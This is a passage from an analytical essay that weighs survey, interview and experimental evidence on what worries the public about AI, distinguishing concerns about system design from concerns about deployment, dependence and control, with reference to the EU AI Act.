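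It is also reasonable to fear misuse and want safer models, since someone who worries about criminals using AI may want developers to build models that refuse to help them. Quinnipiac's 52% and 86% are then parts of the same view, that people are the danger and developers are best placed to limit it. Company liability, which ranked first in Anthropic's survey, also fits this view, because it makes AI companies answer for harm without specifying whether a flaw or a user caused it.

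The demand for safety therefore weakens premise 3 more than premise 1. People can be concerned mainly about how AI is used and still think that better design would help. They are often right about misuse, but would be wrong about the most common fear in Anthropic's survey. A safety standard for self-driving trucks would make it easier for a haulage company to replace Ron Theusch, and would not provide the protection for workers that eight in ten Americans want from the government.

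In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, almost three-quarters thought that ethical or social objections can justify restricting or banning some uses of AI, whatever the economic gain. Making products safe wouldn't satisfy this demand either, because the objection is to the use itself. Most of these people must also want products proved safe first, since 89% of those polled did.

Anthropic's questions about work give the most direct indication of how much people's views would change if AI performed better. Anthropic listed 14 workplace tasks and asked people how well AI could do each one and how much AI they wanted in their own jobs. The better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to use it, which counts against premise 3. But although three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own research.

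## Studies of particular uses, and whether people sort AI as the Act does

Someone who wants no AI in her own research may be glad that a hospital uses it to check her scans. If a pollster asks what she thinks of "AI", she has to pick one of these opinions or average them, and readers of the results can't tell which she did. Some researchers therefore ask about specific uses, such as driverless cars or software that assesses benefit claims.

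Of the 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 covered in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 99 dealt with AI in general. Research on particular sectors suggests that people tend to support AI that assists a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Most of these products use machine learning, so the technique alone can't explain why people welcome one and fear another. Their views may depend partly on the institution involved. Patients, for example, may trust a diagnostic tool because they already trust the health service that uses it.

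This seems to support premise 1, but people could rate uses differently without having any deployment concerns. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, while a mistake by a driverless car can kill someone, so a person who cared only about errors would still fear the car more. Researchers also have to ask what worries people about each use.

### Eight uses in the United Kingdom

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint study with the Alan Turing Institute, did this for eight uses. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had recruited at random. Of the panel members invited, 62% took part. The researchers included extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the population.

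Respondents rated the benefits and the concerns separately, and many saw both. Ninety-one percent considered police facial recognition beneficial, and 39% considered it concerning. The figures were 45% and 75% for driverless cars, 47% and 59% for software that assesses welfare eligibility, and 36% and 63% for mental health chatbots.

They then ticked any number of concerns from a list written for each use. The table gives the most common concern, the share who ticked an item about dependence, and the share who ticked an item about AI performing worse than a person.

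| Use | Most common concern | Relying on AI too much, or losing skills | AI less accurate or effective than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | Doctors will rely on it too heavily (64%) | 64% | 23% |
| Welfare eligibility | Officers will rely on it too heavily; it will take less account of individual circumstances (60% each) | 60% | 35% |
| Loan repayment risk | It will take less account of individual circumstances (59%) | 57% | 25% |
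| Police facial recognition | Police will rely on it too heavily (57%) | 57% | 13% |
| Large language models | Users will lose problem-solving or critical thinking skills (66%) | 66% | Not listed |
| Mental health chatbots | Users will become isolated (68%) | 57% | 49% |
| Robotic care assistants | Patients will miss out on human contact (82%) | Not listed | 42% |
| Driverless cars | They will not always work (69%) | Not listed | 43% |

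Six of the lists included an item about dependence, and it came first or joint first in four of them. Lost human contact, which is mainly a deployment concern, came first in two others. An obvious design concern came first only for driverless cars. This is better evidence for premise 1 than a general poll, because the respondents knew what the AI was for.

Respondents could tick an overreliance item if they worried that professionals would rely on AI "too heavily" instead of on their own judgement. For cancer scans, 64% ticked it and only 23% ticked the item about the AI being less accurate than a doctor, so at least 41% ticked the first without the second. A better system would help those who fear overreliance because they expect the AI to make mistakes. But the 41% may accept that the software is usually more accurate than the doctor and still want a doctor who can catch its occasional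 mistakes.

However, the last column understates design concerns. Only 13% thought facial recognition would be less accurate than the police, but 54% worried about innocent people being accused if it made a mistake. A system that makes fewer mistakes than the police can still lead to false accusations. Other design concerns were nearly as common as the leading ones. 62% feared misleading advice from mental health chatbots, and 59% feared that care robots could hurt people.

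Job loss, the top fear in Anthropic's American poll, came no higher than third on any of the seven lists that included it, with between 41% and 54%. Britons and Americans may differ, but the wording of the question probably matters too. Each named use threatens one or two occupations, such as welfare officers or taxi drivers, while people asked about AI in general may think of every job at once. Job loss may therefore dominate public concern less than the general polls suggest, although the concerns ranked above it on these lists are mostly dependence and lost human contact rather than poor design.

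All eight lists included an item about not knowing who is responsible for a mistake, and between 45% and 66% of respondents ticked it. This is partly a concern about control, because an applicant who can't find out who is responsible can't hold anyone to account. It is also a concern about design, because the problem arises only when the system makes a mistake.

### First impressions and unequal experience

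Many respondents were judging uses they had only just heard of. While 93% knew about driverless cars, only 18% had heard of AI that assesses welfare eligibility. Concern about the welfare use still rose from 44% to 59% in the two years after the previous survey. People who had never heard of this AI can't have been reacting to its performance, even though AI in general improved a great deal over that period.

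The rise in concern is only approximate, because the earlier survey did not cover Northern Ireland and the two samples differed in other ways. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that concern rose for all six uses covered by both surveys, while NatCen counts five, excluding driverless cars.

Concern also varied widely between groups. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, against 39% of the public. More than six in ten of each group worried about false accusations. AI in welfare assessment concerned 71% of Black respondents. Yet 80% of both Black and Asian respondents thought large language models were beneficial, against 63% of the public, so they were not simply warier of technology in general.

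Some concern about facial recognition is about design, because researchers have found some systems less accurate on darker-skinned women than on white men. Vendors could fix that flaw without changing whom the police choose to watch. Two-thirds of Black respondents also feared that officers would rely too heavily on the technology, which is as much a concern about the police as about the software.

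The survey had only 198 Black respondents, too few to establish how much of this difference comes from ethnicity itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no statistically significant effect for Black respondents after accounting for other characteristics, including their general views on technology. Sippy and colleagues analysed the same answers but accounted for political views instead of views on technology, and found a significant effect for facial recognition.

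Income had a more consistent effect. People in households with £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size, saw less benefit relative to concern for most uses, even when the researchers held other characteristics constant. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that they may fear unfair decisions about welfare benefits and loans, which affect them more than most people. But this lower-income group was slightly less concerned than average about large language models (42% against 47%), which people can usually choose not to use.

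### Rules, appeals and explanations

Respondents could also select measures that would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations came first at 72%, up from 62% two years earlier, followed by procedures for appealing to a human specialist (65%) and clear information on how an AI system had made a decision about them (61%).

Much of the publicity reported the 72% as general support for regulation, but the questionnaire option was more specific. Sippy and colleagues describe it as laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies" and guide the use of all AI. A separate option offered assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable, which is much closer to the product checks in the AI Act. Most people valued this official approval of the product, but more wanted rules about use. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 58% chose the assurance and 76% the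 laws. Among the most right-wing third, the figures were 55% and 70%.

Appeals and explanations mostly depend on the deployer, so the demand for both is evidence for premise 3. On another question, 62% thought an automated decision should always come with an explanation, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that people rank explanations above accuracy seems to contradict Dong and colleagues' welfare experiment, in which accuracy mattered more than redress. But the Institute asked which principle people preferred without saying how many more wrong decisions would come with explanations, while Dong and colleagues gave people actual error rates. It is easy to choose explanations over accuracy when the question doesn't mention that, say, another 50 families will wrongly lose their benefits. The survey shows that people want explanations,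 but the experiment is a better guide to how much accuracy they would give up for them.

### Left and right judge the same software differently

Sippy and colleagues used the survey to study political orientation for the British Social Attitudes series. They subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, which gave a score from −3 to +3, and compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third.

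The left and right differed most about the state's use of AI to police people or assess them for benefits. On welfare eligibility, the left averaged −0.6 and the right +0.2. Both were positive about police facial recognition, but the right (1.5) was much more enthusiastic than the left (0.8). They barely differed on cancer scans and had the same negative score for driverless cars. When the researchers compared people with authoritarian and libertarian outlooks, the gap was widest on facial recognition, which averaged 1.6 among authoritarians and 0.7 among libertarians.

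Both sides read about the same software, so its technical properties can't explain why they disagreed. They more likely disagreed about policing and welfare, as they did before AI. Such divisions are much larger for some uses than for others. Politics, age, income, ethnicity, education and digital skills together account for about 16% of the variation in views on facial recognition, but only 1% for mental health chatbots.

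People on the left often expressed their objections as doubts about quality. On welfare eligibility, 43% of them worried about inaccuracy, compared with 28% of the right, and 23% worried about discrimination, compared with 8%. On cancer scans, the gap over inaccuracy was only two points. People who dislike a use may come to doubt that the technology works. If so, some of the design concerns in polls are really objections to the use, and better accuracy figures would do little to remove them. But people on the left may instead know more about past failures of welfare software, in which case better figures might reassure them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

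Politics had much less influence on the demand for regulation in Britain, where income and digital skills mattered more. By contrast, Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, found that people's views on the market and the state were the main predictor of whether they wanted AI regulated. They had expected people with authoritarian views to want more regulation, but these people wanted less, as in Britain, so supporting police technology evidently doesn't mean wanting rules about it.

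### Forty-eight systems and three legal categories

Lima and colleagues set out to test whether people would sort uses of AI into the same categories as the AI Act, something none of the studies above tested. The Act bans some uses, imposes duties on high-risk ones and leaves most of the rest to voluntary standards. Two of the researchers listed 158 possible uses, and two colleagues with legal training classified these uses and dropped the unclear cases. The final 48 were 12 minimal-risk systems (such as one that summarises books), 26 high-risk ones (such as one that decides who gets promoted) and 10 prohibited ones (such as one that infers students' emotions in class).

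The researchers recruited people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States through a survey company, with quotas for age and gender. The abstract mentions 1,421 participants, but the methods section reports 1,413 after exclusions. The second figure applies to the results, because it equals the sum of the four national groups and matches the number of ratings in the analysis.

Each person saw four of the 48 systems, chosen at random. They rated the risk each one posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk). They then said whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or not regulated. For the last of the four systems, they also rated how important ten of the Act's requirements were, again from 0 to 6. About 118 people therefore rated each system's risks, but only about 29 rated the requirements for it.

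Lima and colleagues found that people thought nearly everything was moderately risky. If the public had agreed with the Act, the researchers would have expected scores of around six for prohibited systems, three to five for high-risk systems, and zero to two for the rest. Averaged over all the systems, the risk scores ranged from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for the protection of personal data. The biggest difference between any two of the Act's categories, on any right or value, was 0.67 points.

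People ranked the categories in roughly the same order as the Act. They rated prohibited systems as riskier than minimal-risk ones for 12 of the 13 rights and values. But they reliably distinguished prohibited systems from high-risk ones for only three: liberty, freedom of expression and democracy.

Opinions on regulation varied even less. The study's estimates imply that about 9% wanted to ban a typical minimal-risk system, 14% a high-risk one and 18% a prohibited one. In every category, between 89% and 95% wanted at least some regulation. Only about a quarter of respondents wanted to ban even the least popular systems, such as one that guesses people's politics from their appearance to target political advertising. Americans were about 11 percentage points more likely than Spaniards to want a ban, but the overall pattern was the same in all four countries.

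### What people thought of the Act's requirements

All ten requirements averaged above four out of six. The highest average was 4.58, for making the system accurate, robust and safe, and the lowest was 4.05, for designing it to support human oversight. Ratings again differed little between the Act's categories, by at most about a third of a point.

These results count against a strong version of premise 1, in which people are indifferent to design. People cared about data quality, record-keeping and technical documentation, even for software as harmless as a film recommender. Human oversight came last, which also fits the premise poorly, given how much concern the British survey found about professionals giving up their own judgement.

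But the list could not show whether people care more about design than about use. To keep the questionnaire manageable, Lima and colleagues included the general duties of providers and some rules on disclosure, but left out the duties of deployers. Respondents therefore could not rate how important it was for a benefits office to train its staff, suspend a faulty system or assess its effect on people's rights. They could not rate the right to an explanation either. Accuracy came first, but most of the other items on the list were also design requirements.

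The wording also favoured accuracy. One item combined "accurate, robust, and safe", three qualities that almost everyone wants. The oversight item covered only designing the system to support oversight, with no guarantee that a person would make the decision or have time to review it, so a respondent who wanted a caseworker to decide her claim might have seen little benefit in it. The half-point difference is some evidence that people put performance ahead of this kind of oversight, but weak evidence about whether they want a human in charge.

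### Minimum standards, or 48 vague descriptions?

Lima and colleagues think the public may want minimum standards for all AI, with stricter rules for some uses. European data protection law already works somewhat like this, since its basic duties apply to all processing of personal data and the measures required depend on the risk. The idea fits the 2020 consultation, in which citizens were less keen than businesses to limit compulsory rules to high-risk systems.

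The main alternative explanation is that respondents could not tell the systems apart, or at least not from the information they had. A desire for minimum standards could explain why nearly everyone wanted regulation, but it doesn't explain why the risk ratings were so similar. Someone who wants safety standards for both toasters and chainsaws would presumably still rate the chainsaw as riskier.

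The study gives several reasons why they might have been. Each system had a one-line description, such as "An AI system intended to be used to grade students' written exams". This description left out how accurate the system was, whether a teacher would check the marks and whether a pupil could appeal. One respondent may have imagined a practice test and another a final exam. In a pilot study, people asked to explain what an AI system was often mentioned large language models, so some respondents may have pictured a chatbot whatever the description. Respondents also had to make 52 risk ratings, some on concepts that many people in the pilot had misunderstood, such as the rule of law. Tired or uncertain people tend to choose the middle of a scale.

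Brief descriptions were a particular problem for the prohibited uses, because the Act's bans often depend on details. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, for instance, depends on significant harm, but the corresponding system in the study inferred a person's income to show targeted political advertising, with no mention of harm. The researchers reasonably left the harm out because mentioning it might have pushed people towards a ban, but respondents were therefore not judging quite what the Act prohibits. Their reluctance to ban these systems is only weak evidence that they disagree with the Act.

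Choosing "regulated in some way" also commits a respondent to very little. It was the middle of three options and could mean anything from a label to a licence. A film recommender that uses personal data is already subject to data protection law in Europe, so a respondent who chose this option for it may have wanted no new regulation.

In a conference presentation of the study, Lima and colleagues asked whether all AI systems pose a similar level of risk, and suggested that people may need help to recognise the differences. But people can probably distinguish between at least some uses, since respondents to the British survey, who were asked more specific questions, held very different views of police facial recognition and driverless cars. Both explanations of the four-country study are probably partly right. People seem to want some rules for all AI, as other surveys also suggest, but the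 questionnaire is probably a large part of why the risk ratings were nearly identical.

British respondents distinguished between uses, but not as the Act does. More of them thought police facial recognition beneficial than any other use, yet its live form is on the Act's list of bans. Mental health chatbots were among the least popular uses, but one that its maker sells for general well-being rather than as a medical device would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. If premise 4 required the law to follow average opinion, it would favour looser rules for facial recognition than most Black respondents would be comfortable with.

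The bans may be more popular than the four-country results suggest, since many British respondents wanted laws that prohibit certain uses. People may support banning the worst uses but hesitate to condemn a particular one after reading a single sentence about it. A fuller description might change their minds in either direction, depending on whether it mentioned, for example, a teacher who checks every mark or a school that has stopped employing examiners.

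## Interviews and open-ended answers

A survey that lists possible harms, or describes an AI system in one sentence, gives people something to react to. They can agree that doctors will rely on AI too heavily without having thought of it before. When people answer an open-ended question, they have to come up with the worry themselves, so their answers are better evidence of what was already on their minds.

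Open-ended answers are less complete, because people leave out concerns that they would have ticked on a list. Anthropic's American poll listed 20 harms, and 64% of people chose job loss. When the company interviewed its users around the world and let them name their own concerns, 22.3% brought up jobs or the economy. The two groups differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Open-ended studies are therefore better for ranking worries than for estimating how many people have them.

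Errors come first in Anthropic's interviews, which counts against premise 1, but they make up much less than half of what people mentioned.

### Turning answers into categories

To count free-text answers, researchers must first sort them into categories, a step called coding. Typically, two people read a sample of the answers and write a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. They then sort the same answers separately and check how often they agree.

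A German respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* opposed "allowing our abilities to atrophy" and added that the AI might be working with misinformation. This answer raises both a dependence concern and a design concern, so a coder who could give it only one label would miss one of them.

Coders sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

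If two coders agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1. The two coders in the German study reached 0.63 for the risks of AI legal advice, which they sorted into 20 categories, and 0.73 for the risks of AI mediation. Another coder could have put quite a few answers in a different category.

Language models now do much of this work. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote a codebook from 20 answers, tested it on another 30 and had Claude code the rest. The two human coders scored 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, and including Claude's labels lowered the score only to 0.84. But high agreement shows only that the coders apply the definitions in the same way. If the codebook puts lies and honest mistakes in one category, even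 perfect coders can't separate them.

### A chatbot interviews 80,508 people

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude that asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers.

*Interview with Claude* (2025), a transcript posted online by a visual effects artist, appears to come from this study. Claude first asked what the artist had last used a chatbot for, then what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then when AI had taken a step towards that. It asked only after these questions whether AI might be "developed or deployed" in ways contrary to the artist's vision or values.

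The artist replied that small jobs had dried up because clients now made simple effects themselves with AI. They also described how cheaply someone could turn a few Instagram photographs into fake pornography. When Claude asked what bothered them apart from the money, they talked about the years they had spent learning a craft they loved.

The wording of the question could affect the results. In Anthropic's article, the question is only about how AI could be "developed", which might lead people to think about design. The version in the transcript also mentions deployment. If the wording varied between interviews, it encouraged some people more than others to talk about use.

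Claude then sorted the answers, giving each person one main hope but as many concerns as applied. It could plausibly have placed the artist's answer under jobs, malicious use, and meaning and creativity. The table lists the 13 main categories. The last column matches these to the four kinds of concern, a classification Anthropic did not use.

| Concern | Share of people | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Design |
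| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | Deployment |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | Control |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Dependence |
| Governance | 14.7% | Control |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deployment |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Control |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Deployment |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | Deployment |
| Too many restrictions | 11.7% | Design |
| Well-being and dependency | 11.2% | Dependence |
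| Sycophancy (AI that agrees too readily) | 10.8% | Design |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Design |

People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none. Smaller categories included bias and discrimination, at 5%.

### Counting worries and counting people

The four design categories total 55.9 mentions per 100 people, about 29% of the mentions in the table. The other nine total 137.8, made up of 60.6 for deployment, 49.7 for control and 27.5 for dependence.

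This result depends on the classification, but less than the ranking of harms in the American poll did. Misinformation is the most doubtful case, since one quotation that Anthropic gives under that heading is about an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong, which is a complaint about design. A generous count of design would include all of misinformation, along with malicious use (because safeguards could prevent some of it) and well-being and dependency (because companies can build chatbots to be less absorbing). Design would still have slightly fewer mentions than everything else, at 93.7 per 100 people compared with 100.0.

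As in the American poll, the results also depend on how many categories each kind of concern is split into. Claude could count one person's concerns about control three times, under autonomy, governance and surveillance, but would count complaints about invented facts, fake citations and the time it takes to check them only once, under unreliability.

One person can mention several concerns, however, so adding up Anthropic's percentages can't show what share of its users had a deployment, dependence or control concern. If four people mention only errors, and three others each mention jobs, surveillance and the loss of skills, those three concerns get nine mentions in total and errors get four, even though more people mentioned errors.

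The published figures put the share of people who raised at least one of the table's design concerns between 26.7% and 55.9%. The low figure would be right if everyone who raised another design concern also mentioned unreliability, and the high figure if nobody raised two. For the other three kinds combined, the range is 22.3% to about 89%. The low end is implausible because those people would each need to have raised about six such concerns. If everyone who raised any of these concerns raised two, the share would be about 69% of all respondents. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many people raised only design concerns.

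Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter essay about the interviews, concludes that people are afraid of "the machine working exactly as designed" inside institutions that were already broken. This is a version of premise 1, and much of the table supports it. But the conclusion describes only part of what people told Claude, because their most common concern is that AI does not work as designed.

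Some design concerns also call for opposite remedies. People who thought AI was too restricted, for example because its filters blocked legitimate requests, outnumbered those who raised existential risk by almost two to one. Stricter safety rules might reassure people concerned about existential risk but annoy those who find AI too restricted.

### Errors people have met and losses they expect

The table probably understates how often people talked about errors. When Anthropic also had Claude look for certain subjects anywhere in the interview, 37% of people had raised unreliability as a harm. The figure for cognitive atrophy was 17%, only slightly above the table's 16%.

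Most of those who complained about unreliability (79%) had experienced it, but only about a fifth of those who raised economic displacement had already seen it happen. Of those who raised cognitive atrophy, 46% had seen it in themselves or others. This is more first-hand experience than Anthropic's American poll seemed to suggest, although that poll instead measured how much people would miss AI if it disappeared.

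A concern that people mention often may not be the one that troubles them most. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable output. A lawyer who spent an hour last week checking fake citations will probably mention it, but she may worry more about whether her firm will hire trainees next year. According to Anthropic, many people raised unreliability alongside other concerns rather than as their main one. Concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

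Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) suggests that better AI performance can make people worry more about their jobs. People were more likely to feel that AI threatened their own job if they worked in occupations where Claude is used for a larger share of tasks. For every ten percentage points more of an occupation's tasks, the share of people who felt threatened was 1.3 points higher. People in the quarter of jobs where Claude is used for the largest share of tasks mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the lowest quarter.

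People whose work AI had sped up the most felt more threatened than those it had sped up less or not at all, but people it had slowed down were worried too. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them but still expected it to take their market.

The first group supports premise 3, because a more capable model would give them more reason to worry. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody asked these people about their occupation or how much time they saved, and Claude inferred both from what they happened to mention. The American poll also found that people who used AI daily at work worried less about job loss than people who didn't use it there. Frequent use may reassure people in general, while a job made up largely of tasks that AI does well gives them a specific reason to worry.

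### Legal advice, social robots and medical forums

Smaller studies that ask about one kind of AI help show how much answers depend on the setting. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 488 German adults read a story about Julia, a tenant whose tap water turns brown. She uses AI to draft a complaint, her landlord uses it to learn his rights, and another AI tool at the courthouse helps them agree on a month's free rent. Respondents then described the risks and benefits in their own words, and coders recorded up to three of each per answer.

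AI errors were the risk people named most often for both legal advice and mediation. For advice, gaps in the AI's legal knowledge came second and the lack of a human element third. For mediation, the lack of a human element came second. A more accurate tool would address the errors but would not supply the empathy that some people wanted from a judge.

People raised dependence without being prompted by a list. The coders created the category for fear of dependence after reading the answers, so it reflects what people wrote. A separate category covered people trusting AI's advice too much. However, the story may have encouraged people to think of errors, because it mentions that the courthouse tool didn't answer the parties' questions perfectly.

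Mathur and colleagues gave their participants nearly the opposite instruction, to assume that the AI in the study's scenarios performed at least as well as an average person. In April 2026 they surveyed 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that can read social situations, such as a robot that notices when a hospital visitor is lost. Participants rated the scenarios under that assumption, then described any concerns they had about such AI in general.

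Reduced human connection and data privacy came first, at 16.5% each, followed by overreliance at 14%. Incorrect responses accounted for 10%. This order fits premise 1 better than the German results do, and the instruction to assume competence may partly explain this. With only 200 people, the difference between 14% and 10% could easily be due to chance.

The most common answer was no concern, at 36.5%, more than three times the share in Anthropic's interviews. The survey told people to describe their concerns or write that they had none, which made "none" an easy answer. The result does not show that a third of Americans have no worries about AI, especially since the respondents came from an online panel and half of them used a chatbot every day.

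The study also helps classify concerns about privacy, which is hard to do when a poll doesn't say who might see the data. When participants chose what a robot in their home could record, 76.5% would let an autonomous robot record speech during a conversation if it stored the data locally. Only 4.5% would accept continuous video from a robot that a person controlled remotely and that stored its data in the cloud. In every matched comparison, people were less willing to share data with the remotely controlled robot, whose operator could see the data. Many of them were evidently concerned about who would be watching, which better engineering can only partly address.

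*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what people wrote online without asking them questions. The researchers collected 6,514 posts from 14 medical communities on Reddit and used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort them. Human oversight of AI was the most common concern (31.6%), just ahead of clinical safety (about 29%). Since nobody prompted these writers, the closeness of the two figures is good evidence that people worry about use and design together. A post demanding that a doctor check the AI's work could come from fear of errors, from a belief that doctors should remain responsible, or from both. But the researchers kept only posts about security, privacy or trust, so a nurse who wrote solely about losing her job would probably not appear in the results.

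### What people compare AI to

Researchers can also learn from people who aren't trying to describe a worry. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged about 50 groups into 20.

The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain (about 10% each) and a search engine (9%). Only 0.5% compared AI to a thief. Dependence came up occasionally, as in one answer that likened AI to smartphones and predicted it would make everyone lazier and less capable.

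The question was about how AI works, so the answers don't show that few people feared it. Someone who calls AI a calculator may still expect it to replace her. The changes over time are more relevant to premise 3. The metaphors became 41% warmer, as more people compared AI to a friend or a teacher, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. Feelings about AI therefore don't simply follow beliefs about how well it performs. However, the researchers measured warmth and competence by comparing the metaphors with lists of words, and a warmer metaphor is only loose evidence of a warmer attitude.

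### Why users and the general public may differ

People who use chatbots have had more opportunity to notice errors, such as fake citations. People who have never used one probably know AI mostly from the news, which often covers job losses and deepfakes.

Anthropic's interviewees had also chosen to use AI and to spend time talking about it. The sample therefore leaves out people who refuse to use AI because they fear becoming dependent, and people who tried it and gave up. The order of the questions may have influenced the answers too, because people who had just described the ideal assistant naturally thought of what would spoil it, and making things up is an obvious answer.

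A chatbot user can check an answer, ignore it or close the window. The benefits applicant faces a system that someone else has chosen to use on her, so she has more reason to think about its purpose and who controls it. Many people are in both positions, but an interview that starts with their own use of a chatbot is likely to draw out their views as users.

Experience with AI can't be the whole explanation. The German study sampled the general population and still found that errors ranked first, and how often people used generative AI did not predict whether they thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Verian interviewed British users of AI advice, and more of them worried about AI replacing human judgement than about inaccurate results. These users had much the same kind of experience as Anthropic's interviewees, but Verian got its percentages by asking about specific concerns, so the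 format of the question may affect the results as much as who answers it.

Concerns also varied by region, and nearly half of Anthropic's interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe. Unreliability, jobs and autonomy were the leading concerns in almost every region, but 17% of interviewees in Western Europe raised surveillance and privacy, compared with only 7% in East Asia. Concern about cognitive atrophy was more common than average in East Asia. A European lawmaker should therefore give control concerns somewhat more weight than they have in the worldwide table.

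### Whether discussion would change the answers

Even a good interview mostly records what one person thinks before hearing anyone else's view. Near the end of *Interview with Claude*, when Claude asked whether there was anything to add, the visual effects artist asked what gives Anthropic's staff the right to consider other people's work redundant, and mentioned a single mother doing data entry. This concern about control came up long after the question whose answers Anthropic used for its table of concerns. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that people may move from concerns about income to concerns about power only after they have had time to think.

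A citizens' assembly would test this more thoroughly. Organisers choose members of the public at random, give them several days to hear evidence and question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. Recording members' views before and after would show whether their concern shifts from errors to ownership and power, or fades as they learn more. The interviews and surveys described here can't show this because participants answered alone.

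Amsterdam's Participation Council still wanted the fraud-scoring experiment to stop after the city had acted on some of its advice. This is limited evidence, because the council's members had more at stake than randomly chosen residents would, and their objection doesn't show whether discussion had changed anyone's mind.

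## Experiments on reliance, and how experts rank the danger

Discussion can show whether people still hold a worry after hearing the arguments, but not whether the feared harm occurs. More than half of Americans fear that AI will leave people unable to think for themselves, though few of them depend on it yet. Researchers have begun to test this fear by giving people AI, taking it away and measuring what they can still do. If changing the AI's design prevents the harm, premise 3 is wrong about dependence.

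"Dependence" covers several problems that need separate evidence. In the benefits office, a caseworker might accept a wrong score, or lose the ability to judge a claim herself. A claimant might become so attached to a chatbot that he stops seeing friends. The office might be unable to change supplier. Most of the experiments are about skill, and most of the participants are students.

### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

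*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 maths students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways: with books and notes only, with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, or with the same model set up as a tutor. The tutor had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

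Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Changing the design therefore removed nearly all the measured harm, which is the best experimental evidence against premise 3. But the tutor did not make students any better at maths than their textbooks did.

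The tutor differed from the chatbot both in having the right answers and in withholding them. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, helps separate the effects of these two differences. The ordinary chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. The researchers estimated that it raised practice scores by 36 percentage points on problems it always got right, but lowered them by about 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Many students must have accepted its mistakes, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

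The estimates are too imprecise to show how much those mistakes contributed to the poor exam results. Bastani and colleagues mainly attribute the results to students using the chatbot as a "crutch", since their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Students with the chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. If users can't tell which product teaches them more, they are unlikely to choose the better one without help.

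The tutor also depended on people at the school, not just on good design by a software company. Teachers wrote the solutions and listed the common mistakes for each problem, and staff stayed in the room to make sure nobody opened another program. A student at home could switch to an ordinary chatbot as soon as the tutor refused to give an answer.

### Help from an AI that is always right

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI has the right answers, which addresses the objection to the Turkish results that newer models make far fewer mistakes. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, they gave the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, the solution to every problem in advance.

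The second fraction experiment is more reliable than the first, where the rule for excluding people may have left weaker participants in the AI group. Its 585 participants, counted after exclusions, solved 11 problems with or without AI, then three more without it. The AI group, which had not been warned that it would lose the assistant, solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others. In the reading experiment, which had 168 participants after exclusions, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more of the final reading questions (8% against 1%), but the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second fraction experiment.

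The AI gave no wrong answers to the fraction problems, but people still did worse when they had to work without it. This supports premise 3 if "better design" means a more accurate model, but less strongly if it can also mean a model that helps in a different way. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, but the groups had scored about the same on an earlier test.

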